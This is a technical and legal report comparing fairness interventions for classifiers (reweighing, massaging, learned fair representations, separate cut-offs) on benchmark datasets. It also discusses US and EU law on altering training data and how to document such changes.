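| | Average change in the gap | Share of comparisons where the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions | −0.088 | 74.4% |
| True positive rates | −0.119 | 72.6% |
| Accuracy | +0.020 | 40.0% |

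With these methods, the accuracy gap between groups grew slightly on average, so a team that cares about equal accuracy would usually have done better without them.

Four datasets, three classifiers, 12 budgets, 20 seeds and eight methods should give 23,040 comparisons, but the analysis includes 20,998. Angelozzi and Arcolezi call the failures of learned fair representations rare, but they don't count them or say how many of the missing 9% were failed runs.

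To compare the three types of method, they combined performance U (accuracy or F1) and the gap m into one score, where lower is better:

score = √[0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × m²]

The better of the two leading post-processing methods beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of comparisons and the best method applied during training in 79.2%. The average differences were small, at 0.020 and 0.029. A team would also have to know in advance which method of each type would win.

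When U is accuracy, useless models do too well on this score. Predicting a low income for everyone on Adult scores 0.169, which is better than the 0.229 of the ordinary network in the earlier table. With F1 as U, the same prediction scores 0.707, which is clearly worse. The benchmark has no constant baseline, so we can't tell from its accuracy results alone whether a method found a good compromise or moved towards predicting one label.

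Two further tests support the ranking. Post-processing kept its lead when the researchers tuned it on synthetic records instead of real ones, and tuning the methods that act during training changed little. But the researchers ran learned fair representations only with default settings, which can be far too strong or too weak. The results therefore show how the method performs as most people would first try it, and carefully chosen weights might do less harm.

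### Reordering people within a group

A fairness method can also change who comes first among women, or among men, even though its stated purpose is to reduce differences between the two. Goethals and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. The table compares each method's ranking with the ordinary network's and shows how well the rankings predict the label. The first figure in each cell is for the protected group and the second is for the other group.

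| | τ, disparate impact remover | τ, learned fair representations | AUC, ordinary network | AUC, learned fair representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| COMPAS | 0.88, 0.96 | 0.15, 0.53 | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.59, 0.70 |
| Dutch census | 0.99, 0.99 | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Law school | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.62, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.80, 0.79 |
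| Student performance | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.82, 0.79 | 0.69, 0.64 |

On the Adult and Dutch census datasets, learned fair representations ranked people within each group effectively at random. A woman with a doctorate and a full-time job was no more likely to rank above another woman than below her.

On the Adult dataset, the AUC was 0.623 for women and men together but about 0.5 within each sex. A score based only on sex would have an AUC of about 0.62 there, so the "fair" scores seem to have kept information about people's sex and lost nearly everything else. The parity difference of −0.005 didn't reveal this because almost nobody of either sex scored above the cut-off. If a team lowered the cut-off to restore the original share of high incomes, the people it selected would probably nearly all be men.

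Parity also worsened on two of the other datasets. On COMPAS, the gap between racial groups widened from 0.38 to 0.87 with learned fair representations, and on the student data the gap between the sexes widened from 0.10 to 0.72. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found gaps close to 0 on COMPAS with the same toolkit, AIF360. Differences in data preparation or toolkit version could explain the conflict. Goethals and colleagues report a single figure per dataset without tuning, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

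Reordering people within a group can be justified when bias has put them in the wrong order. Goethals and colleagues proved that separate cut-offs are enough whenever bias preserves the order within each group. For example, suppose a person's fair chance of a high income is their years of education divided by 50, but discrimination lowers every woman's recorded chance by 10%. Women are still in the right order, and lowering their cut-off from 0.50 to 0.45 corrects the bias completely. If employers discriminate against mothers but not against other women, the order among women is wrong too, and a method has to change it. Even then, the team needs a reason to think the new order is better, and a drop in AUC to 0.50 doesn't provide one.

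A method can change the order in which applicants are favoured without changing their scores. Equalised odds post-processing leaves the scores alone, so its tau is 1, but it flips some decisions at random within a group. An applicant near the top can be refused a loan while someone much lower down gets one. This is an important objection to the method, which did very well in the 2026 benchmark.

A team can run the same check on its own data by scoring the same test records with a model trained on the original data and one trained on the transformed data, then calculating tau and AUC within each group. Two models trained on the original data with different seeds will also rank the records slightly differently, and the tau between them measures how much reordering happens by chance.

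### Which method to choose

#### When the labels are trusted

The team should start with an ordinary model trained on the original labels. If it wants equal acceptance rates, using a separate cut-off for each group will usually reduce accuracy the least, and it preserves the ranking within each group. On the Adult dataset, this lowered the neural network's accuracy by 1.3 points and reduced the gap in acceptance rates to 0.005.

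Using separate cut-offs requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision. If the organisation doesn't have that information or may not use it, reweighing is the best first choice, since it needs group membership only during training. The team should then check each group's missed cases as well as the parity gap.

#### When the labels are biased

The team should correct individual errors that a review has found, but otherwise reweighing or a fairness constraint during training is safer than relabelling. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested this by damaging the training data and leaving the test data intact. They flipped up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels and, in separate experiments, removed up to 90% of its records with either label. Reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient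 stayed stable, while many other methods became less accurate and less fair. The experiments did not include learned fair representations or massaging.

In the same experiment, a plain logistic regression trained on the undamaged data was often both fairer and more accurate than fairness methods trained on the damaged data, which is a strong reason to spend money on better labels. Massaging is appropriate only when a review has traced the errors to borderline cases.

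#### When many unknown users will receive the data

The first thing to establish is whether all the users will predict the same outcome. If they will, the producer doesn't need to hide group membership from the whole dataset. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, explain why with a measure ρ, the highest correlation that any function of one variable can have with any function of another. For features X, group A and any prediction u(X),

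ρ(u(X), A) ≤ ρ(X, A)

A model's predictions can't contain more information about group membership than the features it uses, and they often contain much less. Commuting distance, for example, might help identify women but not help predict repayment. A method that makes the data itself fair has to edit that column, while one designed for predicting repayment can leave it alone. Sohn and colleagues therefore edit the data until one chosen model is fair, and derive conditions under which other models trained on the edited data also become fairer and stay useful. Their approach is new, so a producer should still test several types of model.

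Reweighing is a simpler option for a shared outcome, but the weights work only if every user applies them. A producer who can't ensure this should resample the records instead.

No method has worked well enough to be the default when users will predict different outcomes. A producer who must guarantee a limit on the parity gap can use a certified encoder such as FARE and accept the loss of detail. Otherwise, the producer should release a representation only after testing it on several outcomes withheld from training, and should include the original labels. If the representation fails those tests, sharing the original data is better, under an agreement that each user will measure and correct the gaps in their own model.

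#### When one model is enough

An organisation that needs only one model has little reason to transform its data. Adjusting the model's predictions gave the best results in the 2026 benchmark and is easy to undo. Separate cut-offs are better than random flips because the organisation can explain them to an applicant. If the organisation may not use group membership when making decisions, exponentiated gradient is a reasonable alternative, though the remaining gap may be larger. A team that still wants to try learned fair representations should use the scores directly as predictions and compare them with reweighing, separate cut-offs and a constant prediction on the same test records.

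## What the law allows and what to document

Separate cut-offs for women and men did well in the comparisons above, but US law bars employers from using them on employment tests. Nearly every fairness method uses group membership at some stage, so before altering any records, a team has to check whether the law permits that use. That depends on the country, the type of decision, and whether the method requires each new applicant's group or only the groups in the training data.

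### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section, forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

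A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without a sufficient business reason, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court accepted this idea in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which Black workers at a power plant challenged a diploma requirement and a set of tests. The appeals court had let the requirements stand because it found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers because the company had not shown that the requirements measured ability to do the job.

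*DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, by the law firm Hinckley Allen, describes three steps in a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice produces unequal outcomes. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

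An employer that changes records by race to avoid a disparate-impact claim may face a disparate-treatment claim instead. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven tested firefighters for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed. The Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate, well below the 0.8 threshold. The city feared a lawsuit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

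The majority held that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratio was not enough, because the city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative existed. A parity gap by itself would therefore not justify relabelling a dataset.

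But the majority also wrote that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Much of the argument about changing training labels is over whether it is more like designing a test or changing its results.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race. Public employment offices had been reporting scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group, a practice known as race norming. The ban, in section 2000e-2(l) of title 42 of the U.S. Code (2011), covers employment-related tests used in hiring and promotion. It forbids employers to adjust scores, set different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The list does not include age. The ban doesn't apply to lenders, who come under the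 Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That act forbids discrimination by sex and race but has no clause on test scores.

The ban rules out separate cut-offs on a hiring test. Using the disparate impact remover on test scores comes very close to race norming, because it gives each applicant a new score based on their rank within their own group. Learned fair representations also process applicants according to sex if they use separate feature weights for women and men.

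Massaging and reweighing are harder to classify because they use group membership in the training data, but the finished model can score every applicant with the same formula. No court has decided whether changing training labels falls under the ban.

The argument that the law prohibits changing training data in this way starts from the phrase "otherwise alter the results". If a hiring model counts as an employment-related test, its scores are the results, and a developer who changes women's training labels to raise their scores has altered those results indirectly. In some cases this is mathematically the same as adjusting the scores directly, such as when reweighing shifts a logistic regression's scores by a fixed amount for each sex.

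In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst saw Ricci as an obstacle to taking group membership into account when correcting models. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned that correcting an algorithm's results after the fact could raise the same problem as New Haven's decision, and recommended building fairness in from the start.

The opposing argument is that the ban protects the applicants an employer is choosing between. Training records describe past cases, and no applicant has a score yet when the developer changes those records. All applicants then take the same test. Pauline Kim argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that Ricci does not prevent an employer from revising a biased model for future use. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she added that some ways of considering race while building a model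 do not discriminate against white people at all, so each technique needs its own analysis.

Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), concluded that race-aware design should survive a challenge under both Ricci and the 1991 ban, but he treated such design as a form of affirmative action, which needs a special justification. Kim objects to that starting point because it assumes that the technique discriminates.

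Kim's reasoning most strongly supports correcting labels that a review has found to be wrong, since nobody has a claim to an incorrect record. It gives less support to massaging, which changes labels without evidence that any of them was wrong. An employer who relies on Bent's reasoning needs a justification for affirmative action, which the federal government has become much more hostile to since he wrote.

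### The federal position since 2025

The federal government has been abandoning the disparate-impact standard since April 2025. An executive order that month told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, according to Harvard Law School. It also asked the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard. On 15 September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact, the law firm Dorsey (2025) reports.

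In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026, and National Law Review describes similar steps by several other agencies.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026 and declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* summarises the opinion. Under the opinion, an employer would need to show only that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes, and name a fairer alternative that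 works equally well.

The opinion covers the 1978 guidelines, the source of the 0.8 threshold. The EEOC sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 6 July 2026, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to the law firm Ogletree.

Title VII has not changed. The opinion is a legal position of the executive branch and does not bind courts. Ogletree notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the disparate-impact rules. Withdrawing the 1978 guidelines would also deprive employers of a recognised way to defend a test as valid, while leaving them liable under the statute. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the disparate-impact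 rules as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

Employers therefore face legal risk whether or not they change the labels. A rejected woman can still sue over an unjustified gap, and a federal agency is now more likely to object to label changes meant to close it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions, and a team that relabels hiring data by sex should include that practice in the review.

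### Training data under the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates training data more directly. Article 10 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market, must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable measures against any they find.

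The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

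The amendment also moved the rules on using sensitive data for bias correction into a new Article 4a, which already applies. It covers the "special categories" of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a team that compares women with men needs only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR. A team that wants to use ethnic origin under Article 4a has to meet all of these conditions:

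- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The team limits reuse of the data technically and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the team documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The team deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
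- The team records why it strictly needed this data.

Before the amendment, only providers of high-risk systems could use this exception. Deployers (the organisations that use a system) and other providers can now use it too, if they strictly need the data to deal with biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights or could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Commission had proposed ordinary necessity, but the Council and Parliament raised the standard to strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The article permits these additional users to use the data but does not require them to look for bias.

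The ban on sharing causes problems when one data producer serves many users. The producer may use ethnic origin to transform the data but can't pass that column on under Article 4a, so users who receive only the cleaned data can't measure ethnic gaps in their own models. The deletion rule is also hard to apply to methods such as the disparate impact remover, which continue to need the group of every new applicant. It is unsettled whether such continuous use counts as bias correction.

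### When an altered label is an error

Changing a label can help a provider comply with Article 10 or put it in breach, depending mainly on whether the old label was wrong. Correcting labels that an independent review found to be wrong removes errors and bias, while massaging accurate labels adds errors. Learned fair representations produced a dataset in which every borrower has good credit, which could hardly have suitable statistical properties for a credit model. Reweighing changes no records, but the provider still has to justify the population that the weighted data represents.

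A provider could argue that, under Article 10, what counts as an error depends on the system's intended purpose. If the purpose is to predict whom a fair manager would hire, a biased manager's decision may count as an error even if the dataset records it accurately. This argument is plausible for labels that record human judgements but weak for labels that record events, such as missed repayments. No court or regulator has settled the question, and the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

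Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR separately requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law in force (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Replacing names with codes does not remove the accuracy duty if someone can still link the records to people.

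For example, a man who repaid his loan could object if massaging marked him as a defaulter. The bank might answer that the new value is a target for training a model and doesn't describe him. Whether this answer holds is also unsettled. The reference to purpose in Article 5 gives it some support, but it is convincing only if the bank stores the altered label in a separate, clearly named column, keeps it out of his customer file and preserves the original.

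EU equality law also limits preferences for disadvantaged groups. In Kalanke (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women where women were under-represented. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed a man's individual circumstances to outweigh the preference. Relabelling by formula involves no review of individual circumstances, so an employer would have trouble defending it under Marschall if the relabelling determined who was hired. Neither case involved training data, and a court might treat changing old records differently from preferring one candidate over another.

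### Documenting the method

Without documentation, nobody can check or undo a change to the training data, though documenting an unlawful change doesn't make it lawful. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires technical documentation that covers where the training data came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), gives dataset creators a widely used set of questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they processed it and what it is suitable for. One question is whether they kept the raw data as well as the processed version. A datasheet describes the data, so a team also needs to describe the method that transformed it.

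*BiMi Sheets*, by MaryBeth Defrance and colleagues, provides a form for this purpose. It has six sections: metadata, the method, its place in the training process, the type of fairness, the implementation and the datasets used for testing. Each sheet covers one version of the software because versions may behave differently, as AIF360's versions of learned fair representations do.

Defrance and colleagues also checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five toolkits for eight characteristics. For 13 of the 20, they found no clear statement of which sensitive attributes the method can handle, such as those with two groups or with several. AIF360's documentation of reweighing lacked four of the eight characteristics: the general approach, the sensitive attributes it can handle, whether it guarantees fairness, and how it defines fairness.

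The sheets themselves need checking. The sheet for learned fair representations describes a mapping that hides people's group while keeping as much other information as possible, and it lists group and individual fairness as aims. It does not mention that AIF360's main interface overwrites the labels, or that nearly everyone can end up with the same label. It also classifies the method as adversarial learning, although the 2013 method has no adversary. The sheet for the disparate impact remover describes a change to the labels, but the method changes only features. A team that relied on these two sheets would look for altered labels after the wrong method.

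### What to record about a transformed dataset

The form in *BiMi Sheets* has no separate field for recording which parts of the data a method changes, so the team should add one. The table shows what a record could contain if a team used massaging on German Credit.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original labels | Kept in a separate column; the new column is named "credit_massaged" |
| Reason and evidence | The suspected bias, the review that found it, and who approved the change |
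| Method and version | Massaging with a naive Bayes ranker; software version and date |
| Settings | 16 pairs swapped; features used by the ranker; random seed |
| Parts of the data changed | Labels only |
| Changes among women | 16 from bad to good, 0 from good to bad |
| Changes among men | 0 from bad to good, 16 from good to bad |
| Base rates | Women 0.648 to 0.700; men 0.723 to 0.700; overall 0.700 before and after |
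| Agreement with the original labels | 96.8% unchanged; kappa 0.92 |
| Permitted uses | Training and testing a credit model with parity as a stated aim |
| Excluded uses | Estimating default rates; any decision or statement about a person in the data |

For learned fair representations, the team should record the number of prototypes, the three weights, whether the software sums or averages the losses, and the threshold for new labels. For any representation, the team should also name the proxy task, report the results of the transfer tasks and the leakage test, and state the population and period the data covers.

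If the team used ethnic origin under Article 4a, it has to delete that column after the correction, so it should calculate the changes by group first. It can keep the original labels and the totals, but it should merge very small groups before publishing the totals, because a count of one or two could identify someone.
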